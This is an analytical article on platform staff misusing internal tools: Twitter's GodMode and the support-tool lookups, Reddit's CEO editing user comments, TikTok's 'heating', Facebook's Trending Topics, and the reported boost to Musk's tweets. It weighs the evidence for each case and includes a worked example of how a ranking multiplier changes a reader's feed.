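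Changes to an account are easier to notice than lookups of a user's data. If Duysak meant to make a gesture, it worked only because the public saw it. The bitcoin fraud also needed an audience, so Twitter learned of it within hours. A user who loses an account through a bribed employee will notice too, though they will probably blame an outside hacker. But a dissident whose phone number an employee has looked up sees no change, and a foreign government benefits most from the information if that person keeps posting. Abouammo left Twitter in 2015, and the FBI did not interview him until more than three years later.

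Whether someone uses a support tool to change an account or to look up a user also affects what the company can repair. Twitter restored Trump's account in minutes and most of the accounts it had locked in July 2020 within days, but it could not take back what the Saudi official had learned about its users.

Workers who are paid to abuse their access are harder to deter than those who act out of irritation. Someone who is irritated on their last day at work will probably do it once, but a worker with buyers has a reason to continue until caught. A thief could buy a changed email address for $250, while a state was willing to pay $300,000 for information about two people. A company can't expect the fear of losing a job to outweigh the larger sum.

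Requiring two people to approve account changes is a reasonable defence, since agents rarely need to replace the email address on a senator's account. It would be unworkable for lookups, because support agents see private details in much of their ordinary work. A company can instead show each agent less, record every search and have someone review the records.

Former employees told Menn and colleagues that after earlier failures, including the Saudi case, Twitter had improved its logging of what staff did. This seems to conflict with what Zatko told senators, that Twitter generally couldn't detect improper lookups, but both may be right if Twitter logged its support tools well and its production systems badly. In that case, an engineer working for a foreign government would have been much harder to catch than a support agent.

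## Posting as another user and editing other people's posts

If someone inside a platform writes a post under a user's name or edits a user's existing post, readers see an ordinary post and have no reason to doubt who wrote it. By contrast, visitors to Trump's account after Duysak deactivated it saw an error page and knew that something had happened.

Staff can post as another user or edit other people's posts because a platform stores the text of each post in a database with a record of the account it belongs to, and displays the two together. Readers have to trust the company to show words that the account's owner typed. Many sites mark edited posts, but a person who changes the text directly in the database can bypass the software that adds the mark.

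The hijackers of July 2020 had to lock owners out of their accounts before posting in their names. Staff with the right access do not need to change the password, so the owner stays logged in and may not notice anything unless they look back at their own posts. An owner who does notice will struggle to prove the change, because everyone else sees the altered copy. Once people know that staff can write in a user's name, genuine posts also become less reliable, because anyone can disown an embarrassing one by blaming the staff.

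### Twitter's "GodMode"

In October 2022 an anonymous Twitter engineer complained to the FTC that any engineer at the company could tweet from any account, using an internal program known as "GodMode". The engineer acted through Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm that also represented Zatko. The Washington Post reported the complaint in January 2023.

The whistleblower told the Post that GodMode let staff tweet for advertisers who couldn't do it themselves. That service requires access only to the accounts of advertisers who have asked for help, but GodMode allegedly worked on every account. After some people inside Twitter objected, engineers renamed it "privileged mode". The whistleblower said only the name changed, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023).

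To use GodMode, an engineer would download its code from the company's repository, change one setting from FALSE to TRUE and run it on a production machine, which engineers could easily reach from their own computers. The complaint put the number of workers who could do this at about 4,000 since 2016, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New Twitter whistleblower says privacy lapses continued into Musk era*. That roughly matches Zatko's figures for the number of engineers, but it was out of date when the press published it, because Musk had cut the whole company to fewer than 2,000 people.

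When Zatko testified to Congress, another engineer warned Twitter's security executives that many staff could still use GodMode, a program for tweeting as other people. The engineer had asked years earlier for it to be closed or limited. According to the complaint, his warning led to the discovery that engineers could also use it to delete anyone's tweets and restore tweets that users had deleted. Restoring a deleted tweet could be as damaging as forging one, and harder for the user to deny, since they did write it.

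The line of code that allowed deletion carried the comment "THINK BEFORE YOU DO THIS", which seems to have been the main safeguard. The complaint alleged that Twitter could not log which engineers, if any, used or abused the program, and BNN Bloomberg reported that one engineer had described its use as based on "an honor system".

#### Allegation and finding

The evidence that GodMode existed is fairly good. This complaint came from an engineer and included screenshots of the code and photographs of chats with colleagues, whereas Zatko's similar claim was hearsay. In one chat, the whistleblower suggested a way to run the altered code, and a co-worker replied that there was an easier one, comparing the system to a car with the window cracked and the keys in the visor. The co-worker was joking with a colleague, not trying to persuade a regulator, so he probably did think it was that easy.

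A second former security engineer told the Post that they also knew about the problem and that Twitter was working on improvements when they left in late 2022. This supports the whistleblower's claim that the flaw was real, but also suggests that Twitter had not simply ignored it.

The evidence that engineers could still use GodMode under Musk is weaker. The whistleblower filed the October complaint two weeks before Musk took over, so it can't show what happened afterwards. That claim rests on what the whistleblower told congressional staff, the FTC and reporters in January, after leaving the company. Several security staff who had recently left told the Post that security had become much worse under Musk, but that is a more general complaint.

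The complaint alleged a dangerous capability and false public statements about it, but did not allege that any particular tweet had been forged. Twitter's executives had said in 2020 that they had fixed the problems behind that year's hack. The whistleblower called this a lie and claimed that the company had removed the function from one interface but left other ways to use it.

Twitter did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and neither its head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, nor its former chief executive, Parag Agrawal, responded to the Post. We can infer little from their silence, since a company under FTC investigation has good reason not to comment whether or not an allegation is true. In January 2023 BNN Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear whether Twitter had fixed the problem.

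On 7 February Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC to investigate. His letter called the complaint "compelling and corroborating evidence" of Zatko's concerns, but cited only the Post's article. The complaint was about engineers, but the letter warned more broadly that any of Twitter's "thousands of employees" could take over accounts. The FTC was already examining Twitter's compliance with its earlier settlement, and FTC staff had spoken to the whistleblower that January.

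### Reddit's edited comments

In November 2016 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted changing users' comments. Reddit is made up of separate forums called subreddits, run by mostly unpaid moderators. That month the company closed a subreddit about "Pizzagate", a baseless conspiracy theory that prominent Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. The subreddit's members had repeatedly posted people's personal information, according to the Daily Herald's *Behind Reddit's crackdown on pro-Trump board, 'most toxic users'*.

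Furious members of r/The_Donald, a popular subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, posted obscene comments about Huffman and included his username, spez, so that Reddit would notify him of each one. He replaced his username in those comments with the usernames of The_Donald's moderators and left the insults unchanged, so the members appeared to be abusing the people who ran their forum.

Amelia Tait, a journalist quoted in *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (Tsai, 2016), wrote that Huffman had also deleted comments. Most other reports describe only the change of names, which is what he admitted to.

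#### How users caught him

Reddit normally marks an edited comment with a small asterisk after the timestamp. Tait pointed out that the comments Huffman changed had no asterisk, so someone reading one for the first time would have seen no sign that it had been edited.

According to Business Insider's *The CEO of Reddit confessed to modifying posts from Trump supporters*, members of The_Donald noticed the changes on the afternoon of Wednesday 23 November and accused Reddit's leaders of tampering. Digital Trends reported that a moderator raised the alarm and that Huffman confessed in the same thread. It dated the alarm to 24 November, although the article first appeared on the 23rd. The users also had proof. Flores reported in *Reddit CEO Admits He Changed Comments Critical Of Himself* that The_Donald posted an archived copy of the thread from before the changes.

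Huffman was easy to catch because he altered comments in a forum whose members already suspected Reddit of censoring them, and he turned their insults against people they supported. If he had changed one word in an old comment by a user with no archived copy and no allies, he would very likely have got away with it. Dan Luu, whom Tsai also quotes, wondered whether other staff had done the same thing and gone unnoticed because most people aren't paranoid enough to check.

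#### What he admitted

The altered names stayed up for about an hour. Huffman wrote in his first comment that it "does get old getting called a pedophile constantly". He also wrote that as chief executive he shouldn't play such games, and that he had fixed everything. He added that Reddit's community team was angry with him and that he wouldn't do it again.

Two days later he told the Washington Post, "I abused my power to give the bullies a hard time." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reddit's CEO regrets trolling Trump supporters by secretly editing their posts*, he had intended to restore the comments after a few hours and had wanted the moderators to experience what he went through every day. The article also reported that the edits broke Reddit's policies for employees.

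He could legitimately have banned The_Donald instead. He told the Post that he would have done so if its members had treated another employee that way, and several moderators elsewhere on Reddit were already asking him to ban it for other reasons. He refused because he thought a ban "would create a mess". One of those moderators, angry about the edits, then leaked the group's chats with him. In the chats, another moderator told him that he had united them with The_Donald in opposing his mistake.

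He had edited users' posts before. In 2009 he replaced a homophobic slur in posts with the word "fog", according to Gizmodo Australia, and he had also corrected typos in thread titles when users asked him to. Correcting a title at the author's request is harmless. The 2009 edit seems well meant, but it made people appear to have written something they hadn't. By 2016 he had apparently come to think he could rewrite a post if he had a good enough reason, and he may have felt that being insulted all day was one.

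#### What Reddit promised

Huffman apologised at length on 30 November. He described the edits as an "attempt to troll the trolls" and said he had thought he might find common ground with the community by meeting them on their level, according to SlashGear's *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing comments, adds r/all filtering*. He promised again not to repeat the edits and said he would spend less time posting on Reddit.

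Huffman explained that engineers with access to production data could edit comments, and Gizmodo Australia reported that Reddit was tightening that access. This was the most useful promise, but users could not check it, and it did not settle whether the chief executive would keep his own access. A visible mark on every altered comment, including any changed in the database itself, would have addressed the problem more directly, but the press reports of the announcement don't mention one.

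Most of the announcement concerned users' behaviour. Reddit had identified "hundreds of the most toxic users" and would punish them with anything from warnings to permanent bans. Posts that The_Donald's moderators pinned to the top of their forum would no longer appear in r/all, a popular listing of posts from across the site. Users could also now filter subreddits out of that listing.

Huffman had reasonable grounds for these measures. The_Donald had been using pinned posts to bypass normal voting, and a moderator of another Reddit forum said its members had made a specific pipe-bomb threat. But it was awkward for him to announce the measures while apologising for his own misconduct towards the forum, and many of its members thought he was punishing them for his mistake.

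### What each case can support

GodMode is evidence of how many people may have been able to forge or delete a post, but not of how often anyone did. Tweets are public and the owners of busy accounts read their own, so if engineers had often forged tweets from those accounts, some owners would probably have complained publicly. Deletions and forgeries on abandoned accounts could have gone unnoticed, however, and an owner who found a strange tweet might well have blamed a stolen password.

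Reddit's chief executive, Huffman, confessed to altering other people's words over a personal grievance, in breach of his own company's policy, and archived copies support his confession. This one case doesn't show how common such edits were at Reddit or elsewhere, and Huffman's behaviour is a poor guide to that of Twitter's 4,000 workers. An engineer who forged a tweet risked being fired, whereas Huffman ran Reddit and was still in charge a week later, although many members of The_Donald had demanded his resignation.

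He also doesn't fit neatly into either category of insider. He broke a staff policy, as a rogue employee might, but he had the power to rewrite it. He made the change himself, so no subordinate had a chance to refuse. Requiring another engineer to approve any change to a user's words might at least have given him time to calm down, if that engineer felt able to say no to the chief executive.

Doubts about Reddit comments as evidence in court could outlast the edits. Tait noted that a Reddit user had faced a court case over his comments two months earlier. After November 2016, a defendant in a similar case could truthfully say that Reddit's chief executive had changed comments without leaving a visible trace. That shouldn't be enough to get a genuine comment thrown out, but it gives the side disputing the comment a reason to ask for an independent copy or Reddit's internal records. Twitter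 might have had no record of who had used GodMode, if the whistleblower was right about the logs.

Reddit may have taken a legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American websites from liability for what their users write. Keith Lee, also quoted by Tsai, pointed to a defamation suit against the publisher Gawker, which a court allowed to proceed on the claim that Gawker's editors had written anonymous comments themselves. The same reasoning could apply to a rewritten comment. If a user had accused Huffman of paedophilia and Huffman had replaced his own name with a moderator's, he would have chosen the target of the accusation.

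## Staff who raise or remove posts by hand

Reddit's Steve Huffman changed what people had written. Staff can also change how many people see a post without editing it.

Staff may be able to boost a post past its ranking score, or to drop an item such as a news topic from a list. Each of these changes affects one item, whereas the multiplier that Twitter's engineers reportedly applied in 2023 affected all of Musk's posts. A boosted post looks like an ordinary recommendation to readers. Someone whose post is removed may not suspect anything either, since most posts never reach a wide audience.

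### TikTok's "heating"

In January 2023 Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could make a video popular by hand, which they called heating. Forbes relied on internal documents and six current and former employees, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*. An employee entered the number of views a video should get and the system delivered them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. The views came from the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. Heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of all daily video views, according to an internal guide called the MINT Heating Playbook.

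The main purpose seems to have been commercial. Forbes's sources said TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands by raising their view counts. TikTok's spokesperson, Jamie Favazza, said the company promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. These purposes overlap, because TikTok also wants to keep celebrities who have just joined. But creators without a partnership lose some places in the same feeds to heated videos.

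Some TikTok employees used heating to boost their own accounts and those of people they had personal relationships with, including spouses, according to Tubefilter (2023), citing documents that Forbes reviewed. This broke company policy. One account received more than 3 million views this way. An internal document recorded the case, which suggests that TikTok could trace at least some misuse, though only after the account had received those views.

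Favazza told Forbes that only a few people, based in the US, could approve content for promotion there, and that this content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. The playbook's 1–2% figure was a share of views, while Favazza apparently counted videos, so the figures could both be right. If they are, and they cover the same feeds, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video, which is plausible for a tool designed to make videos go viral. If Favazza instead counted every showing of a video, the figures contradict each other.

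The claim about "a few people" also does not cover how many employees could ask for a video to be promoted, or how many outside the US could heat videos for other countries.

TikTok did not label heated videos. Futurism noted that social media companies generally have a similar button, but generally tell users when they have used it. TikTok had for years described the For You page as a personalised feed ranked by an algorithm, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok ‘heating’ revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven*. Jasmine Enberg, an analyst at the firm, said creators had joined because they believed any well-timed video could go viral. A label would have easily corrected this impression, although brands would probably have valued a labelled boost less.

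By then Oracle, an American software company, had begun auditing TikTok's algorithms, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). The audit was part of Project Texas, TikTok's effort to assure Americans that their data was safe and that nobody was manipulating recommendations. Testimony from March 2023, on file at the Maryland General Assembly, describes a plan for inspectors to check that the feed relied only on users' behaviour and "established and auditable promotion and filtering decisions". So TikTok intended to keep promoting videos by hand, but in a way that inspectors could audit.

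To catch an employee who manually boosts, or "heats", a spouse's video, auditors would need a record of which employees heated which videos and a way to identify employees' spouses. Inspecting the code would not be enough, because the code would be working as designed.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

In 2014 Facebook launched Trending Topics, a short list of subjects that people were discussing, shown separately from the main News Feed. On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that the people running the list had kept conservative stories off it and added other stories that weren't trending. The next day John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook. He asked whether the company kept a record of these decisions and how many conservative stories its staff had excluded, according to the committee's *Thune Seeks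 Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*.

Facebook (2016) answered him in a letter that explained how the list worked. An algorithm looked for sudden increases in posts about a subject and put likely topics in a queue. Contractors hired by Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing firm, reviewed the queue and wrote a short description of each topic they accepted.

The reviewers needed a way to reject topics because the algorithm picked up a lot of junk, such as "#lunch", which spiked around noon every day. They called this "blacklisting", and it removed a topic from the queue for up to about 24 hours. Osofsky wrote in *Information About Trending Topics* that they rejected about 40% of topics, while the figure in the letter to Thune is as many as half.

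Reviewers could use "injection" to replace a badly chosen topic with a better one, such as "Kentucky Derby" in place of "Thoroughbred Horse Racing". A leaked manual also let editors add a new topic, but only if it already appeared in their review tools, according to The Next Web's *Leaked Facebook manual shows editors have near-total control over trending topics* (2016). Reviewers could also "boost" a topic if it led coverage at five or more of ten chosen news outlets. A boosted topic was more likely to appear in a user's list, though the user's own interests still mattered more.

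During the dispute, Facebook renamed "blacklisting" to "revisit" and "injection" to "topic correction". The new names describe the tools' normal uses more accurately, but the tools could still do the same things.

A blacklisted topic came back only if people were still posting about it when the timer ran out. Reviewers could also reject a story that was more than two days old and had no significant developments. A reviewer who blacklisted a story for a day twice in a row might therefore keep it off the list until it was too old to qualify. The main protection was that a colleague might pick it up between the two blacklistings. In February 2015, for example, one reviewer removed a topic about remarks on vaccines by Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, because the posts attached to it were poor. Another reviewer put it back in the queue once the posts had improved.

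#### Facebook's internal review

Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, supervised the investigation. His team interviewed every current reviewer and some former ones, checked logs of more than 600 decisions on the topics named in the press, and analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days. The team found no evidence of systematic political bias. Reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, according to Stretch's *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics* (2016).

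Some of the evidence behind this conclusion is weak. The reviewers all said they knew of no bias, but Facebook had just announced that breaking the guidelines was a fireable offence. The letter also points out that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had trended more than 160 times. That rules out a ban on Cruz, but it doesn't show how often reviewers turned down equally newsworthy stories about him.

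The private messages are more convincing. The former contractors had named the conservative comedian Steven Crowder as someone Facebook suppressed, and he never appeared as a trending topic. But in April 2015, a year before the accusations, a reviewer flagged a Crowder video to colleagues as "news we need" and explained that the supporting posts weren't good enough yet. Someone trying to suppress the video is unlikely to have pointed it out to colleagues.

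The analysis of approval rates covered only the 90 days before the letter. The accusers had already left, so much of what they described had probably happened before that period. Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014, so most of the feature's first year remains unexamined.

Overall rates would also miss small-scale abuse. A reviewer who wrongly blacklisted one conservative story a week would have done so about 13 times in 90 days, which is 0.4% of the decisions analysed. Facebook admitted that it could not rule out isolated actions by someone with an improper motive.

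The review did find a rule that could have produced much of what the former contractors saw. Until July 2015, reviewers could not accept a topic unless its first 12 posts included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook conceded that the rule might have delayed or blocked stories that the major news organisations weren't covering. If conservative stories tended to start on smaller sites, even a fair reviewer would have held back more of them than other stories.

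Thune accepted the findings fairly warmly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* also records his complaint that the system had "relied on human judgment" more than Facebook had previously acknowledged. Facebook promised refresher training and closer supervision, and said it would drop boosting and the lists of news outlets.

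#### Trending without its editors

On 26 August 2016 Facebook laid off the editorial team. It said in *Search FYI* that people would still check that topics were real events but would make fewer individual decisions. Three days later, according to Poynter (2016), it apologised for a false trending story that Fox News had sacked its presenter Megyn Kelly for backing Hillary Clinton.

The Washington Post then followed the trending lists on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five indisputably fake stories and three profoundly inaccurate ones, about one every two working days, according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*. One claimed that the September 11 attacks were a "controlled demolition", and another came from a well-known satirical sports site.

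The cause was probably the new rule more than the lack of people. The editors had been told to verify topics against other news sources. The engineers who replaced them had to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or one article and five related posts, a standard that a popular hoax easily meets.

The Post's count is probably too low, because Facebook personalised the lists and the reporters watched only four of them. Without a similar count from when the editors worked on Trending, we can't tell how much worse it had become. In January 2017 Facebook began showing everyone in a region the same topics (Facebook, *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, 2017), which would have made a count like the Post's easier.

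Facebook removed Trending in June 2018. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Hardiman (2018) wrote that people had found the feature less and less useful and that it accounted for under 1.5% of clicks to news publishers.

### Google's travel-ban emails

In September 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported on emails that Google employees exchanged in 2017 about President Trump's travel ban, which temporarily barred people from seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the US. According to Arab News' *Google staff discussed ways to fight Trump travel ban* (2018), the discussion began two days after he signed the ban, and one of the emails came from an employee in the Search Product Marketing division.

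Google employees discussed changing search functions to show users how to donate to pro-immigration organisations and contact lawmakers. Laursen (2018) reported in *Google Just Keeps Giving Trump More Ammo Against Big Tech* that they also wanted to counter "islamaphobic" and "algorithmically biased search results" for terms such as "Islam" and "Hispanic". None of these changes were made, according to Malay Mail's *WSJ* (2018).

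Steering users towards donations for one side of a political dispute would have been campaigning, but correcting biased results is part of a search company's job if the results really are biased. The employees may have sincerely thought they were. The emails show that some staff were willing to consider using search for a political cause, but not that they could have done it. Someone in marketing would probably have needed an engineer's help. The ideas went nowhere. If that was because a manager or an engineer said no, Google's safeguards worked, but the employees may just have lost interest.

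### Telling discretion from abuse

A TikTok employee can heat his wife's video with the same tool he uses to heat a promising singer's. A log can record the video, the number of views and the employee's name, but it won't show why he chose that video unless the company requires him to give a reason.

Personal favouritism is the easier kind of abuse to detect because someone can check the employee's connection to the account. A company can stop employees from promoting their own accounts and require them to declare their relatives' accounts. The company will miss some friends and side deals, but an employee who hides an interest they had to declare has at least broken a clear rule.

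Political bias is harder to prove. Facebook told Thune that reviewers had never added "Black Lives Matter" in the period covered by the surviving logs, but that they had added "Ferguson", about the police shooting of Michael Brown in Missouri. Facebook explained that its algorithm at the time failed to pick up subjects that people kept discussing heavily for a long time. That may well be true, but a reviewer who wanted the shooting to get more attention would also have added it. One way to test the explanation is to check whether reviewers added other long-running stories too, including ones that mattered to conservatives, which would require complete logs of many decisions.

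Stricter rules make abuse easier to spot. Facebook's guidelines gave reviewers six reasons to set a topic aside. Some are easy to check afterwards, such as whether the list already had a better version of the topic, but calling a source "unreliable" depends much more on the reviewer's opinion. Facebook found no political bias in how reviewers used that reason, but dropped it in May 2016 because it gave them too much discretion. However, editors also stop hoaxes by judging whether sources are reliable, as the Megyn Kelly story showed three months later.

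Facebook could have kept its editors and published the topics they rejected, with the reason for each. Outsiders could then have looked for a pattern without relying on Facebook's own investigation. Publishing rejected hoaxes would have given them some publicity, but probably less than putting them on the trending list.

A second reviewer may not help if most of the team leans the same way politically, because they may all find the same story unimportant without thinking they are suppressing it.

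Company policy can be a poor test of abuse. TikTok's rules allowed staff to "heat" a brand's video, or boost its views by hand, to win the brand's business, but treated heating a spouse's video as misconduct. An internal audit based on those rules would catch only the employee who helped a spouse. A creator who lost views to the brand could not point to anyone who had broken the rules. If every heated video had carried a visible label, users would at least have known about both kinds.

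## Changes to Twitter's ranking to favour its owner

Twitter's engineers reportedly changed the ranking program in February 2023 to raise every post by the company's owner, Elon Musk, rather than raising single posts by hand. The main source is *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a report in Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies. Musk denied it.

### The night after the Super Bowl

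On Sunday 12 February 2023, Musk and President Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles, who lost the Super Bowl that night. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions (the number of times Twitter showed it). Musk had almost 129 million followers, but his tweet got just over 9.1 million impressions before he deleted it. He flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area the same night to demand answers from his staff.

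At 2:36 on Monday morning, Elon Musk's cousin James Musk, who worked at Twitter, sent engineers an urgent message on the company's internal chat. He wrote that "we are debugging an issue with engagement across the platform" and asked for help from anyone who could write software. The issue was only with Elon Musk's account. About 80 people worked through the night, testing explanations for why his tweets weren't reaching as many people as he thought they should.

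Musk's reduced reach had two plausible explanations. Many people had blocked or muted him in the preceding months, which would have cut his reach even if Twitter's system was working properly. But the system may also have been faulty. It usually promoted authors whose posts did well, yet by some internal estimates Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have.

By Monday afternoon the engineers had deployed code that "greenlit" all of Musk's tweets, letting them skip the filters applied to other people's tweets. The code also boosted his tweets by a factor of 1,000 and exempted his account from the rules that stop one author from flooding the "For You" feed. Inside the company this was called a "power user multiplier", although Platformer's sources said it applied only to Musk.

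People who opened the app that Monday found a dozen or more of Musk's tweets and replies. He had posted some of them during calls with the engineers to test whether the fix was working. One internal estimate was that more than 90% of his followers were now seeing his tweets. When users complained, he told them to "stay tuned while we make adjustments" to the algorithm, and on Tuesday he posted a meme of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding milk to a woman labelled "Twitter". By then the engineers had lowered the factor but not removed it. Platformer did not give the new number.

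### Musk's denial

On Friday 17 February, Musk replied in a tweet that the media had wrongly reported that his tweets "were boosted above normal levels" (quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*). He cited a review of his likes and views over six months, relative to his number of followers. He admitted that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets, but said Twitter had fixed it.

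Musk also attacked the article's source. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*, reported his claim that the "bogus" article came from someone who had been on paid leave for months and had already accepted a job at Google. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who wrote the article, called this "completely false" and stood by their reporting. Musk did not name the employee or explain why he suspected them.

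The bug would explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, but not why the replies were all his. A fault in how the feed treated replies should have filled it with replies from every popular account, but people were complaining only about Musk's.

Musk's argument from likes and views concerns how many people saw his tweets, while Platformer's claim was about what engineers had done to the code, so both can be true. If a fault had been holding his tweets down, a large boost might have brought them back to roughly normal. Platformer itself reported that Tuesday's tweets, at around 43 million impressions, were only at the high end of his recent average.

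Someone who had been on leave for months could not have described the overnight session first-hand, but Platformer cited internal documents and interviews with several people, and its story matches what users saw on Monday. Twitter very likely gave Musk's tweets special treatment. The exact factor is less certain because no outsider has examined the code that was running that day.

Even if the system was wrongly showing Musk's tweets half as often as it should, that wouldn't have justified the reported fix, because exempting one account from the filters doesn't correct the error. Engineers could have looked for the error and corrected it for everyone it affected.

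### What a factor of 1,000 does to a feed

The feed ranks each post by a weighted sum of the reader's predicted reactions, and the reported boost multiplied that sum.

For a reader with hardly any interest in Musk, the feed might score a friend's news 0.9, a football clip 0.5 and a tweet by Musk 0.002 (all scores here are invented). Musk's tweet would come last, and with about 1,500 candidates in the pool, the reader would probably never see it. Multiplying its score by 1,000 raises it to 2.0 and puts the tweet at the top, although the reader is no more likely to enjoy it than before.

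Lowering the factor quickly helps this reader. The tweet outranks the friend's news only if the factor is above 450, and the football clip only if it is above 250, so at 100 it is back in last place with a score of 0.2. But a reader with slightly more interest in Musk, whose feed originally gave the tweet 0.02, would still see it at the top. A smaller boost is harder to notice because it mostly affects people who don't mind Musk very much.

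The other part of the change was lifting the limit on repeated posts by one author. Platformer didn't explain how that limit worked in 2023. X's code from August 2026 has a limit of this kind, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the release, describes: an author's first post keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and the share never falls below 25%. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the two settings behind these figures, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. They fit the formula

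Share kept = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by the same author that the feed has already counted. Applied to four tweets by Musk, the limit makes an obvious difference:

| Post | Original score | Multiplied by 1,000, limit lifted | Multiplied by 1,000, limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's first tweet | 0.002 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Musk's second tweet | 0.0015 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Musk's third tweet | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
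| Musk's fourth tweet | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Friend's news | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Football clip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the limit in place, the reader sees two tweets by Musk, then the friend's news and the football clip, then Musk's other two. Without it, the first three posts are all Musk's, and the football clip comes last.

For most readers, though, such a limit would barely matter. It cuts a score by at most three-quarters, so a boost of 1,000 would still multiply the score by at least 250. If each of Musk's tweets originally scored 0.01, all of them would outrank the friend's news with or without the limit. Only a firm cap, such as no more than two posts in a row, would counteract a multiplier that large. If Twitter had such a cap in 2023, the engineers had to remove it to produce the feeds that users described.

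Platformer called the boost both "a factor of 1,000" and "a constant score", and the article doesn't settle which one Twitter used. The difference would matter most for readers who strongly disliked Musk, because a multiplier still takes some account of the reader. Someone likely to block or report him might have a negative score for his tweets, and multiplying it by 1,000 would push the tweets even further down. A constant score would put them at the top for that person too.

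### Measuring Musk's reach from outside

Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, collected figures on Musk's tweets through Twitter's API, the service that lets outside programs request data. Nickels (2023) reports in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* that Musk's impressions rose 737% in the hours when the engineers had reportedly changed the ranking, and that his daily impressions nearly tripled.

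The timing of the increase supports Platformer's story, but its size is harder to interpret. The daily figure is more sensible to use than the hourly one, because an hourly percentage can look enormous if the hour before was quiet. Several things could have contributed to the daily increase. Musk was posting test tweets, his sudden appearance in everyone's feed was news, and repairing a genuine delivery fault would also have raised his numbers. The published figures cover only his account, so they don't show whether other large accounts rose at the same time. The counts also came from Twitter, and Platformer warned that there were good reasons to doubt them.

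Still, a near-tripling fits poorly with Musk's claim that nothing had gone above normal levels, unless his tweets had done unusually badly in the days before. They may have, since some of his tweets earlier that month had drawn fewer than 8 million impressions.

Twitter had announced that it would end free access to its API, including for researchers, and charge at least $100 a month, so anyone who wanted to repeat this kind of work soon had to pay.

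#### The "author_is_elon" label

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code, and programmers immediately found a label in it called "author_is_elon". Other labels marked authors as Democrats, Republicans or "power users". Because the code came out six weeks after Platformer's report, the "author_is_elon" label looked like an admission that the report was correct.

The label for Elon Musk's tweets in Twitter's code was probably used only to measure their performance. A comment in the code stated that the author lists were "used purely for metrics collection", according to Ars Technica's *Twitter posts the code it claims determines which tweets people see* (2023). *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that senior engineers at Twitter confirmed the label tracked how Musk's tweets were performing. Musk called it "weird"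 and said he was hearing of it for the first time, according to IFLScience's *Elon Musk says he had no idea his name was encoded*, and Twitter removed the labels.

The label did not boost anyone by itself, but a measurement can influence a feed if people act on it. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that Twitter fed its metrics about Musk into the platform it used for experiments. At least historically, Twitter had used the results of those experiments to decide whether to launch a change. If engineers tested a ranking model that readers liked better and saw that it cut Musk's views by a tenth, those who had watched him fire a colleague over his view counts would think hard before launching it, even if nobody ordered them not to.

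The multiplier's absence from the published code doesn't clear Twitter either, because the release was incomplete and came too late to show what was running in February. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk fulfills Twitter code and blue check promises but only partly* (2023), a product manager who had analysed the code said a former Twitter engineer told him that the company had published only about a fifth of the algorithm. That claim is second-hand, but nobody seems to have thought the release was complete.

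#### The jump in July 2024

Graham returned to the subject in 2024 with Mark Andrejevic of Monash University. They first compared Musk's account with those of other prominent users, then compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democrat-leaning ones. They looked for a structural break, a date when the usual level of engagement shifts abruptly, and found one around mid-July. In their abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, they suggest that changes to the platform had affected every account they examined.

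Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* also reports that Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democrat-leaning ones, and that the gap widened towards the end of October. According to the article, the researchers thought Musk's own rise was too large to be random variation or to have come from his endorsement of Donald Trump making him more popular.

However, the endorsement is hard to rule out as an explanation. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. If far more people then wanted to read about American politics, a break in the data would be expected on that date in all the accounts, and that is where it appeared. heise online's headline, *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date*, is much more confident than this evidence justifies. Tech Policy Press'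 *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* more reasonably called the findings preliminary.

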